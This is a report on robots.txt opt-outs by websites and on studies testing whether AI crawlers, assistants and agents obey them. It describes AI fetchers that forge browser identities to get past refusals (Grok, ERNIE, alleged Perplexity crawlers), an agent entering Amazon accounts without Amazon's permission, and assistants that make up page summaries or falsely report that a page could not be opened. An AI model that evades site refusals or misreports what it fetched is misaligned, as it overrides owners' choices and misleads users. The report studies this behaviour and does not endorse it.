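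Privacy research describes a similar arrangement, in which the companies that supply cookie banners determine much of what web users appear to consent to. Those companies' defaults often favor collecting data, while the platforms in Lawenda's study set defaults that favor the rightholder. AI companies may still not respect those defaults. Earlier privacy signals, such as the browser setting Do Not Track, had an effect only to the extent that the companies receiving them accepted them as the user's own choice.

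Platforms could instead ask each owner at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, which would leave a record of an explicit decision. They could also refuse crawlers by default and tell owners how to change the setting, which would protect more sites but leave more doubt about what the owner wanted. With no default, the decision would belong entirely to owners, and most would not make one. The default also matters commercially for small shops, because a platform can make thousands of them visible or invisible to AI assistants by changing it.

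### What goes in the denominator

A measurement can also go wrong after the researcher has collected the files. On November 25, 2026, AnswerIndex, a website that measures how sites treat AI crawlers, checked the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular websites on the Tranco list. It first reported that 25.2% of 7,083 sites blocked GPTBot, but four days later it corrected the figure to 16.8% of 6,368 sites, according to a note in its *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026).

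The difference consists of 715 sites that returned error code 401 or 403 instead of their robots.txt file; no site had changed its rules. AnswerIndex had counted these 715 as blocking every AI crawler, although the robots.txt standard allows a crawler to treat such a site as unrestricted. About 1,070 sites had a readable rule against GPTBot both before and after the correction. Dividing by all 10,000 domains gives 10.7%, but that treats every site AnswerIndex couldn't read as open.

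The correction mattered even more for search crawlers. The share of sites blocking OAI-SearchBot fell from 16.2% to 6.7%, so more than half of the apparent refusals had come from sites that expressed no view about OpenAI's search product. AnswerIndex's first edition had added the same 715 sites to every crawler's count, which made the blocking rates for training and search crawlers look more similar than they are. In the corrected figures, between 14.3% and 17.8% of sites block each training crawler, while no more than 9.8% block any one search crawler or user-triggered fetcher.

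The error also made it look as if blocking had risen slightly across all crawlers, because 27 more sites had begun refusing requests for the file in the six days since AnswerIndex's previous count. Of the 6,317 sites with a readable file on both dates, only 27 changed any of their rules for AI crawlers. One of them, Fox News, began blocking eight training crawlers at once.

Some of those 715 sites may well want to keep AI crawlers out. A firewall that blocks an unfamiliar program is a stronger barrier than a line in a text file, but a firewall that blocked AnswerIndex's program might still allow GPTBot. Excluding these sites is right for a count of consent signals, but it probably leads to an underestimate of how many sites are closed to AI crawlers in practice.

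In the same census of the most popular sites, 1,129 published an llms.txt file, which is meant for AI systems to read. That is slightly more than the number that refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

Young companies are even less likely to block AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled 600 websites of business software and financial technology startups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and got usable responses from 569. Of these, 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler and three (0.5%) blocked an AI search crawler. In 15 of the 18 cases, the robots.txt file named the training crawler, so a person or a template had deliberately singled it out. The three search blocks had no clear explanation and may have been side effects of general rules. Every site that blocked an AI search crawler also blocked at least one training crawler. The researchers run a company that measures visibility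 in AI answers, which gives them an interest in the subject, but they fixed their rules for reading the files before collecting the data.

Their study also shows that counting mentions of a crawler is a poor way to estimate how many sites block it. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, appears by name in 98 of the startups' files, but only 11 sites block it. Most of the companies that name it either let it in or keep it out of pages other than the six common ones the researchers tested.

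| Sites counted | What counts as a refusal | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German domains on the Common Crawl list (Lawenda) | Any AI training opt-out | 0.70% |
| Startup websites (Mehri and colleagues) | Rule against a training crawler on at least one of six pages | 3.2% |
| Random sample of Slovak domains (Lawenda) | Any AI training opt-out | 4.30% |
| Top 10,000 sites with a readable robots.txt (AnswerIndex) | Rule against GPTBot | 16.8% |
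| German sites in the top 10,000 (Lawenda) | Any AI training opt-out | 31.3% |
| Top news publishers (BuzzStream, in Search Engine Journal) | Block on at least one training crawler | 79% |

### Refusing everyone except a list

Some news publishers now use robots.txt to list the crawlers they accept instead of the ones they refuse. An asterisk group blocks the whole site by default, and a separate group admits each accepted crawler. This allowlist also blocks crawlers the publisher has never heard of, if they obey the file. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and Deck reports that most English-language news publishers restrict only a fraction of them.

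Dow Jones switched to an allowlist in May 2026 for all its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. The Journal's list allows more than 60 bots. Three belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones' parent company, News Corp. Reuters and Time switched to allowlists at about the same time. The Atlantic had already limited access to bots that are covered by a licensing deal or send it significant traffic.

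Allowlists, which refuse all bots by default, are still rare. Known Agents examined 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites and found that about 2% use one. Many of those sites belong to News Corp, including The Australian and, in Britain, The Times and The Sun. Here too, one company's decision can account for the signals on many sites, but News Corp owns its newspapers, so it has much clearer authority to speak for them than a shop platform has to speak for its shops.

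Reuters doesn't expect the file to stop every crawler. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Reuters executives describe it as a way to open negotiations and as a public benchmark for spotting scrapers that take content without permission. To get onto the list, a bot has to contribute to licensing, traffic, advertising income or the running of the site. Reuters monitored its bots for two years before choosing which to allow, and it reports no loss of visitors since. That is encouraging for other publishers, but it is weak evidence for sites that haven't studied their traffic, because Reuters already knew which bots it could block without losing revenue.

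Reuters says maintaining such a list needs constant attention, and Time's list of about 70 bots includes the automated systems that keep its own website running. Simpler files also contain mistakes. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reports that Anthony Katsur, who heads the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, described many typos and misconfigurations in publishers' files. A survey may therefore count a publisher as refusing AI crawlers even though its file fails to refuse the ones the publisher meant.

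The statistics can also miss the strictest publishers. Lawenda's method leaves out asterisk groups, so an allowlist without a separate rule against an AI crawler would not count as an AI opt-out. It would not count as a refusal under the large AI companies' new training signal either.

### Blocking inside the network

A website can also turn crawlers away at its server or through a network such as Cloudflare's, without changing its public robots.txt file. People Inc., the magazine publisher, has blocked crawlers this way by default since the beginning of 2026. When it moved from a list of blocked bots to a list of allowed ones, the number of user agents it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. The purpose is to make scraping slower and more expensive, according to Lindsay Van Kirk, a senior vice president at the company quoted by Digiday. A scraper that has to rent home internet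 connections to get past the block earns less from the content. The switch also broke the company's email syndication for about five minutes, because the partner systems check every link before publishing.

Network-level blocks do not appear in the files that researchers collect. A site may allow GPTBot in robots.txt while its network blocks it, and neither Lawenda nor Mehri and colleagues could detect that. Their figures cover what sites declare, so they probably understate how many sites block AI crawlers.

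Cloudflare has the most influence over these hidden blocks because its network is so large and it offers the controls even to customers who pay nothing. In July 2025 it began asking owners of new domains whether they wanted to block AI crawlers. A year later, in Lee and Becker's blog post *Your site, your rules*, it announced that it would set new defaults for them on September 15, 2026. On pages with ads, new domains would block training crawlers and agents (both user-triggered fetchers and web agents) but still allow search crawlers. Cloudflare reasoned that an owner who places an ad on a page wants a person to see it.

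Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot collect pages for both search and training, and under the plan Cloudflare would have applied the strictest setting that matched. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, pointed out that an owner who had blocked training would also have blocked Google's search crawler. Owners could decline the change before September 15, but if they missed the notice, their sites could have dropped out of search results because they had blocked AI training.

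Cloudflare changed its plan before the deadline. Its *Have it both ways* (2026), published on September 15, presents a new control as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. When a site owner selects "Disallow AI Training", Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It lets the three companies' mixed crawlers in for search and adds a request not to train to the site's robots.txt. Owners can still choose a full block, which now also shuts out Googlebot. Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026) observes that once a mixed crawler has fetched a page, its operator decides what happens to the content. For these crawlers, the setting is therefore a consent signal rather than a block on training.

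In August, Cloudflare also began to connect its hidden bot controls with the public robots.txt file. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a feature that keeps a site's robots.txt in line with its bot settings, whether the owner chose those settings or left the defaults in place. Domains that carry advertising now refuse AI training by default, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026). An opt-out in a Cloudflare site's robots.txt may therefore now also be a default, and researchers will find it harder to treat these files as evidence that the owner chose to opt out.

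According to Rijo, 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training and under 1% block search. Since roughly a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare, its sites that block training would make up around 3% to 4% of the web, about the same as the share of sites that opt out in the Czech Republic. Those blocks are now becoming robots.txt rules, so the next surveys may well find a sharp rise in opt-outs even if few site owners have made a new decision.

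## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt?

Most large AI companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt in the two controlled experiments that tested them, which both ended in early 2025. ByteDance's Bytespider ignored it in both. User-triggered fetchers have complied less often and less consistently. Compliance figures mostly exclude scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers.

### Four files on one university site

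Besides logging traffic to 36 Duke University websites, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment on one of them. They put up four robots.txt files in turn, each stricter than the one before. The first restricted very little and was the baseline. The second specified a delay of at least 30 seconds between requests, the third allowed bots to access only a limited part of the site, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. For each of the three stricter files, they calculated a compliance ratio between 0 and 1.

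| File | Compliance ratio | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crawl delay | Gaps of at least 30 seconds, divided by all gaps between a bot's visits | 0.618 |
| Limited access | Requests for what the file permits, divided by all requests | 0.314 |
| Full refusal | Requests for robots.txt itself, divided by all requests | 0.261 |

Suppose a bot visits 11 times while the second file is up. If seven of the 10 gaps between visits last at least 30 seconds, the bot's ratio is 0.7. Under the fourth file, a bot may request only robots.txt, so if it requests that file three times and 97 other pages, its ratio is 0.03.

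The averages fall as the files get stricter, and Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. But the average for full refusal, 0.261, combines very different bots. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User all scored 1.000, meaning they requested only robots.txt. Bytespider scored 0.028, and headless browsers (browsers that a program runs without a visible window) scored 0.011. For a publisher deciding whether to refuse GPTBot, GPTBot's own score is more useful than the average.

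### How a bot can get the wrong score

The three ratios don't measure the same thing, so the fall from 0.618 to 0.261 is weaker evidence than it looks. A slow bot that visits once an hour passes the crawl-delay test without reading robots.txt, but would score close to zero against a file that disallows all crawling. Some of the decline therefore probably comes from the crawl-delay test being easier to pass by accident. Crawl delay is also not part of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, so a bot can ignore it and still comply with the standard.

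The scores are also less informative for bots that made few visits. A bot that visits only once leaves no gap between visits to measure, so the study counts it as compliant with the crawl delay. When robots.txt disallows the whole site, a bot that fetches the file once and leaves gets the same score of 1.000 as one that checks it every day for weeks and never requests a page, though the second record is much better evidence of obedience.

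The full-refusal ratio can also be too high for a bot that breaks the rule. A bot that fetched robots.txt before every page and then took the page anyway would score 0.5, because half its requests would be for the file. Just after a file changes, the ratio can be too low for a crawler acting in good faith. The standard advises crawlers not to rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so a crawler can follow the old rules for up to a day.

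Some bots never fetched robots.txt, and Kim and colleagues found that AI search crawlers in particular rarely checked it. A bot that requests pages without fetching the file has not checked the rules under its own name, but its operator may have a copy that another of its bots fetched. A bot that never visits leaves no record. It may have read a refusal earlier and stayed away, which would be compliance, or it may never have found the site.

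Forged names also cause errors. If an impostor visits as GPTBot and ignores the refusal, GPTBot's score drops because of a visit OpenAI didn't make. Forgery mostly makes well-known crawlers look worse, since impostors benefit from using a name that sites admit and honest crawlers have no reason to use a false one.

Researchers can reduce this error by counting only visits whose origin has been verified. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) did this for four weeks of traffic to Glasp, a site that hosts summaries of YouTube videos. They counted a user-triggered fetch only if Cloudflare had marked the visitor as a verified bot. Nearly all the verified fetches came from ChatGPT-User. Claude-User accounted for less than 0.2%, and no request under the name Perplexity-User passed. Some of those Perplexity-User requests may still have been real, because Cloudflare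 may not verify Perplexity's program. Counting only verified visits excludes impostors, but it also excludes real visitors whose identity nobody has confirmed.

### Waiting for crawlers to come

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, avoided some of these problems by building two test websites. One site's robots.txt disallowed every crawler with `User-agent: *`, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025, identifying crawlers by user agent string and network address. Where a company published no list of addresses, they checked whether other people had seen the same crawler coming from the same part of the network.

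Nine AI crawlers visited the site unprompted, and seven of them obeyed its robots.txt: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider fetched robots.txt but downloaded pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file. The researchers confirmed that this visit came from OpenAI but could not explain it, since nobody on the team had asked ChatGPT about the site.

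In both experiments, GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt and Bytespider did not. Together the results are stronger evidence than either alone, because one team used an established university site and the other used new sites with almost nothing on them. Bytespider fetched robots.txt in the second experiment but did not obey it, so researchers shouldn't treat a fetch as a sign of obedience.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 professional artists, 119 of whom had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 77% of that group doubted that AI companies would respect it. Judging by the crawlers' behavior, these artists were too pessimistic about the largest companies' training crawlers, but not about Bytespider.

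However, seven out of nine is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. The researchers had a list of 24 names, but three are labels like Google-Extended that no crawler uses. Of the 21 real crawlers, 12, including Perplexity's search crawler, never visited the study's two obscure sites in six months. The nine that followed links there probably belong to large, well-organized companies, which also have the most to lose from ignoring a refusal.

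The researchers then tested programs that visit a page only when a user asks them to. In November 2024 they asked AI assistants to open pages on the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products first requested robots.txt and, when it disallowed them, fetched nothing else. The team also tried the 5,000 most popular third-party apps in ChatGPT's app store. The apps that could fetch web pages used 23 different crawlers. One of the 23 obeyed robots.txt, another tried to fetch the file but had a bug, a third usually skipped it, and the remaining 20 never requested it.

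Many of these apps were probably small projects whose developers used a standard download tool and never thought about robots.txt. The effect on a site owner is the same as that of deliberate disobedience, and it is harder to prevent because nobody can list the crawlers of thousands of small apps by name.

### ChatGPT-User's mixed record

A third team found ChatGPT-User violating robots.txt. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues set up a web server, disallowed one folder for ChatGPT-User in robots.txt, and asked ChatGPT to summarize a page in that folder. The server log for March 28, 2025 shows that ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and, within the same second, the disallowed page. OpenAI's documentation said at the time that ChatGPT-User would respect such a restriction.

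This was one test on one server, but the result is unambiguous because the researchers controlled both the file and the question. It conflicts with the test by Liu and colleagues four months earlier and with the score of 1.000 at Duke. OpenAI may have changed the program between the tests, or ChatGPT may have several ways to open a page, only some of which follow robots.txt. More recently, *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a November study of AI search agents, found that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not honor robots.txt. By then OpenAI no longer promised in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would.

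A score from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a user-triggered fetcher does today. This matters more as these fetchers make more requests, and Cloudflare saw their requests rise more than 15-fold in 2025, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. The favorable results for training crawlers are just as old, but the newer experiments don't contradict them.

Cui and colleagues also looked for violations without a server log. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five websites whose robots.txt files disallowed ChatGPT-User, including Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes, with 20 questions per site. Between 36% and 60% of the answers were exactly right, which the researchers took as proof that ChatGPT-User had visited the sites. When asked about a security camera shop that disallowed four AI bots, ChatGPT answered 60% of the questions correctly and Perplexity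 56%, while the assistants from Cohere and You.com got none right.

The correct answers show that current information from these sites reached ChatGPT, but not which program collected it. A search engine that the site allows could have recorded the same price that morning, and an album's chart position appears in many other places. Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* tested 12 assistants with a cleaner design. It put a unique secret string on a page that robots.txt disallowed, then checked both the assistant's answer and the server log.

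### One company, several names

An experiment suggests that counting how often a bot fetches robots.txt can be a very misleading way to judge whether it follows the rules. Silvers (2026), in *Feeding the Crawlers*, built a website for a fictional company and filled it with an almost endless supply of computer-generated pages. The site had a valid robots.txt file and didn't slow down or block AI bots. In five months it served a billion requests, of which 1.8 million were for robots.txt.

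ClaudeBot fetched robots.txt 244,916 times, about once for every 258 of its requests. GPTBot fetched it five times while making more than 150 million requests, but other user agents from the same company had fetched it very often. GPTBot's count alone would suggest gross neglect of the standard's 24-hour advice, especially since the site had many subdomains, each with its own robots.txt.

| Company | Name that fetched robots.txt most | Name that made most requests |
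| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot: 194,888 fetches | GPTBot: 5 fetches, 150.7 million requests |
| Meta | Facebook's scraper: 104,157 fetches | Meta-ExternalAgent: 1 fetch, 32.6 million requests |
| Google | Googlebot: 8,210 fetches | Googlebot's mobile version: 1 fetch, 5.5 million requests |

Each company probably has one program fetch robots.txt and share the rules with its other crawlers. If so, a log study that treats every name as a separate bot would wrongly count GPTBot and Google's mobile crawler as hardly ever checking the file. Sharing doesn't explain every low number, though. Amazonbot fetched the file 137 times for 41.6 million requests, and Silvers lists no other Amazon crawler that might have fetched it instead. The experiment also can't show whether any of these bots would have obeyed a refusal, because it was designed to attract them.

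Names are unreliable in other ways too. Meta's documentation calls its user-triggered fetcher Meta-ExternalFetcher, but Liu and colleagues never saw that name. Meta's assistant used the names FacebookExternalHit and Meta-ExternalAgent, which Meta also used to collect training data. When Cui and colleagues had Google's Gemini research their test site, the fetcher used the name "Google", which isn't on Google's list of crawlers. If an operator hasn't published a fetcher's name, a site owner can't refuse it by name, and a researcher can't easily tell which rule it should have followed.

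Comparisons between bots have a similar problem. A newer agent may have a low violation count only because few sites mention it in robots.txt, leaving it few refusals to violate, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*.

### Refused pages that arrive by another route

Even if every crawler obeyed robots.txt, text from sites that refuse AI training could still end up in a model. Cui and colleagues tested whether models had memorized such text. They took 2,622 sentences from English-language sites that refused the crawlers of five AI developers, choosing only sentences that Google could find in at most one place. They gave a model the sentence before each one and asked for the next. Of the 1,796 sentences tried on commercial models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produced very close matches for 112, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 95, OpenAI's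 GPT-4o-mini for 65 and Cohere's Command-R for 33.

The dates don't support the researchers' reading of these as possible violations of robots.txt. They collected the refusals in April 2024, but the sentences tested on the commercial models were published before May 10, 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, so no site could have refused it by name when those sentences came out. The problem is clearest with OpenAI's GPT-2, which nearly reproduced 12 of the sentences but dates from 2019, four years before any site could have refused GPTBot by name.

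Each prompt to the commercial models also began with a list of the words in the missing sentence, which a capable model might arrange correctly without having seen the original. The method produced no false matches in a check on text that a model had certainly not seen, but that check used OPT, an older open model, and a different procedure. The researchers acknowledge that licensing deals and resold datasets could also explain some matches. The results are still good evidence that a refusal does nothing about copies made earlier.

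AI developers can also get web pages from Common Crawl's archive instead of crawling sites themselves. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Some sites disallow GPTBot but allow CCBot, so a developer can get the disallowed pages from the archive without any crawler breaking a rule. FineWeb, a popular training dataset built from Common Crawl, contains 197,151 pages from 75 sites whose written terms forbid AI training.

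*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace which crawler supplies which chatbot. The researchers set up 20 websites about invented subjects. Each site contained ten details, such as a person's hometown, that were different for every crawler that visited. One crawler might read that Alice is from New York, and another that she is from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had probably got its information through the second crawler, and repeated matches made coincidence unlikely.

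Several chatbots repeated details that the researchers had given only to search engines' crawlers, in some cases contrary to what the chatbot's provider had disclosed. Some answered from stored copies after a page had gone offline. Once a search engine had indexed a site, adding a refusal to robots.txt did little to keep its content out of the answers. This can happen without any crawler disobeying robots.txt, because a site that admits a search engine's crawler lets it copy the page, and the search engine may pass the copy on. So even if ChatGPT-User had a compliance score of 1.000, a site owner who refused it could still find the site's content in ChatGPT.

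### Scrapers without a name

The ratios and counts so far depend mainly on visitors that identify themselves. Seiden and colleagues found that many chatbots fetch pages under the name of an ordinary browser, and some switch between several browser names. A study that sorts traffic by declared name would leave out these visits, so the operator's official crawler could still score 1.000.

The busiest visitor to the decoy site made 247.6 million requests, about a quarter of the total, and claimed each time to be Chrome on an Android phone following a link from Google. Its traffic jumped every hour exactly on the hour, which people's visits don't do. Silvers attributes it to Qwen, the AI model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, but the presentation doesn't explain why. If the attribution is based on network addresses, it is uncertain, because Alibaba also rents servers to other companies.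 The visitor fetched robots.txt 91 times, but it gave no crawler name, so the site's owner could hardly have written a rule aimed at it.

That case was easy to spot because of its size. A scraper that requests a few hundred pages a day from rented home internet connections would leave no such pattern. Even if an owner noticed it, the log would contain only an address and a false name, so the owner couldn't tell which company sent the scraper or why. The owner also can't tell from a log what happens to a page after the server sends it. For example, a company could fetch a page to answer one question and later train on the stored conversation, without changing anything in the owner's log.

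For this reason, it is easier to show from logs that a company broke a rule than that it kept one. One verified request for a disallowed page establishes a violation, but months without such a request show only that the company's declared crawler stayed away. The company could still use an undeclared crawler to fetch the page, as Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing in 2025, which Perplexity denied. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot are therefore direct evidence about those two crawlers, but only indirect evidence about everything OpenAI and Anthropic collect.

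Tracing words from page to answer avoids some of these problems because it works even when a visitor gives a false name. But it misses cases where an assistant opens a disallowed page and uses nothing from it in the answer. *Do generative AI assistants respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by tracing assistants' web access beyond their visible answers. Lawenda cites it alongside the studies at Duke and on the two test sites as a measurement of what crawlers do.

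Undeclared collection for training is even harder to detect. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a planted word soon after a crawler collects it, but a model trained on the page might not be released for months. The model would also have to memorize that word among trillions of others, and most text that appears on only one web page leaves no trace that questioning the model could reveal.

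## Do the same rules bind an agent acting for a user?

AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a program fetches a page because a person asked for it. Google and Perplexity say their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file, OpenAI says robots.txt rules may not apply to its fetcher, and Anthropic says Claude-User obeys them. The question is harder for web agents, because many of them look like an ordinary browser to the site.

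### A visit or a replacement for one

The case for an exemption rests on a comparison with browsers. Chrome doesn't check robots.txt before opening a page, and nobody expects it to. If a person asks an assistant to open the page instead, the site still gets one request on behalf of one reader. Koster designed robots.txt for programs that follow links through whole sites, which put a very different load on a server. Google also lists fetchers that few publishers would object to, such as Read Aloud, which reads a page aloud at a user's request. If robots.txt applied to Read Aloud, a site could stop people from listening to a page that they could still read in a browser.

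Publishers reply that a browser displays their page, with its ads and subscription offers, while an assistant takes what it needs and answers the person, who may never visit the site. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* gives figures from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers. In the first half of 2026, European publishers in TollBit's data received one visit from an AI app's user for every 179 visits from AI bots. Like Cloudflare's ratios, this one includes bots that never bring readers.

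Publishers that refuse AI companies may also lose readers. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and the loss also appeared in data on people's browsing. This counts against the view that assistants only take readers away. But the study covered AI crawlers in general, so it doesn't show what would happen if a publisher refused only user-triggered fetchers.

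Much depends on who chose the page. When someone pastes an address into a chat and asks for a summary, the assistant is doing roughly what a browser does. The comparison is much weaker when someone asks which dishwasher to buy and the assistant opens a dozen reviews, because the software chose the pages and the person may not know which sites it used. A robots.txt rule for ChatGPT-User can't separate the two cases, because OpenAI uses the same name for both.

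### What the companies promise

Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI said that robots.txt applied to all three of its main programs, OAI-SearchBot, GPTBot and ChatGPT-User. It then removed ChatGPT-User from that statement, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. OpenAI now writes that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the action. This wording leaves OpenAI free to follow or ignore a site's refusal, though PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User will ignore the file.

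OAI-SearchBot determines whether a site appears in ChatGPT's search answers, and OpenAI promises to respect the wishes of sites that refuse this crawler. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* points out that owners who refuse both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User give up that visibility, while ChatGPT-User may still fetch their pages.

Google distinguishes more plainly between automatic crawlers and user-triggered fetchers. According to its overview, its ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically, while its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent to the second group, a name for AI agents that run on its servers and navigate websites or perform actions for a user, such as Project Mariner. This broadens the category considerably, from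 programs that typically make a single request to agents that can work through a whole site.

Anthropic says that ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User all honor robots.txt and won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. If a site owner blocks Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve the site's pages to answer a user's question. Anthropic separately documents Claude-Agent, its name for the browsers it hosts so that Claude can complete tasks for users. The promise about the other three programs may not cover Claude-Agent.

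### Twelve assistants and twenty-four secret pages

Search Engine World's test of 12 assistants, mentioned earlier for its use of secret strings, gives some idea of how these policies work in practice. For each assistant, the testers made two pages on a small website they ran, one allowed by robots.txt and one disallowed. Each page had its own reference number and an unguessable address that no other page linked to. The testers pasted each address into the assistant's chat, asked for a summary and the reference number, and recorded every request that reached the server.

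An assistant's own account of what it did is poor evidence, since a language model can make up a plausible summary of a page from the words in its web address. It couldn't make up the page's reference number, so a correct number in the answer showed that the assistant had obtained the page. If the number was wrong and the log contained no request, the assistant had made up its answer. Perplexity made the opposite error when it claimed it couldn't open a page that, according to the log, its fetcher had just downloaded.

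Only one assistant had received each secret address, so the testers knew which assistant was responsible for a request even if the visitor gave a false name. The allowed page served as a control, because an assistant that opened it but not the disallowed one had evidently been able to reach the site.

Search Engine World found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the disallowed page, but the other nine assistants did. Mistral's fetcher identified itself by its real name and fetched the page anyway. Microsoft Copilot's request came through Diffbot, an outside scraping company, and looked like Chrome on Linux. xAI's Grok used 17 network addresses in countries including France, Mexico and Brazil, each posing as a browser on a Mac. Baidu's ERNIE fetched the allowed page under the name of Baidu's known crawler but requested the disallowed page under forged names. This switch looks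 like deliberate evasion, although a system that automatically tries another route after a failure could produce the same pattern.

| Assistant | Operator's current policy for user-triggered fetches | Disallowed page in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Robots.txt may not apply | Left alone |
| Perplexity | Generally ignores robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal | Left alone |
| Claude | Obeys robots.txt | Left alone |
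| Gemini | Generally ignores robots.txt | Fetched |

So two of the three assistants that obeyed belong to companies that don't promise to. The test was run only once, on one site, and the count of three out of 12 assistants is a poor guide to the share of fetches that respect robots.txt, because people use some assistants far more than others. Pasting the address also made each request as much like a browser visit as possible. Someone who accepts the browser comparison would see nothing wrong with Gemini's fetch, but could still object to Grok's disguises.

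### TollBit's counts

TollBit has data from many more sites. Its *State of the Bots* report for the first half of 2026 draws on 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit also sells publishers a paywall for bots and agents, so it stands to gain customers when publishers stop trusting robots.txt.

The best-known figure from TollBit's 2026 data is that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. Search Engine Journal describes this as a share of fetchers, though TollBit may have meant a share of their requests. TollBit's older figures were shares of requests. Its *State of the AI Bots* put violations at 13.26% of AI bot requests in the second quarter of 2025. For the fourth quarter, Digiday reported 30% of AI bot scrapes overall and 42% for ChatGPT-User alone. The 15% figure is therefore not evidence that violations halved in 2026.

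In Europe, 9% of sites disallow Claude-User and 13% disallow Perplexity-User. In North America, the share is 26% for each. These figures don't measure how many sites either agent visited against the owner's wishes.

ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt, and so did Bytespider and Youbot, the bot of the AI search company You.com. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. The ChatGPT-User figure therefore measures how often the bot doesn't follow publishers' robots.txt rules, which OpenAI no longer promises it will do. The figure also suggests that the good result in the 12-assistant test doesn't hold across the web, which fits ChatGPT-User's mixed record in earlier experiments.

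The European figures may not carry over to other publishers. The median European site in TollBit's data had its refusals ignored nearly three times as often as the median North American one, and nobody has established why. A researcher at the International News Media Association told Digiday that the report's findings could result from TollBit's mix of customers. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome didn't find that bots target European publishers more heavily, but they compared amounts of traffic rather than ignored refusals.

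### Perplexity against Cloudflare and Amazon

The sharpest dispute over a fetcher began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around sites' refusals. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the sites, and Perplexity described their content in detail. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, it then received requests labeled as Chrome on a Mac from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare estimated this traffic at three to six million requests a day across its network and withdrew Perplexity's status as a verified bot.

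Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. It said that most of the requests came from Browserbase, which rents out browsers in the cloud, and that Perplexity accounted for fewer than 45,000 Browserbase requests a day. Perplexity may well be right about the volume, but that doesn't explain how it could describe the test sites, which is the stronger part of Cloudflare's evidence. Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler. That defends such fetches, but it doesn't explain why a fetcher with a good reason to visit would need to look like a person's browser.

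Amazon took a similar complaint to court in November 2025, suing Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said the agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser and that Perplexity continued after Amazon told it to stop. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the customer's rights, and that Amazon wanted shoppers to keep seeing its ads.

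In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based partly on who is likely to win. She found that Amazon would probably prove that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the order on hold later that month while Perplexity appealed.

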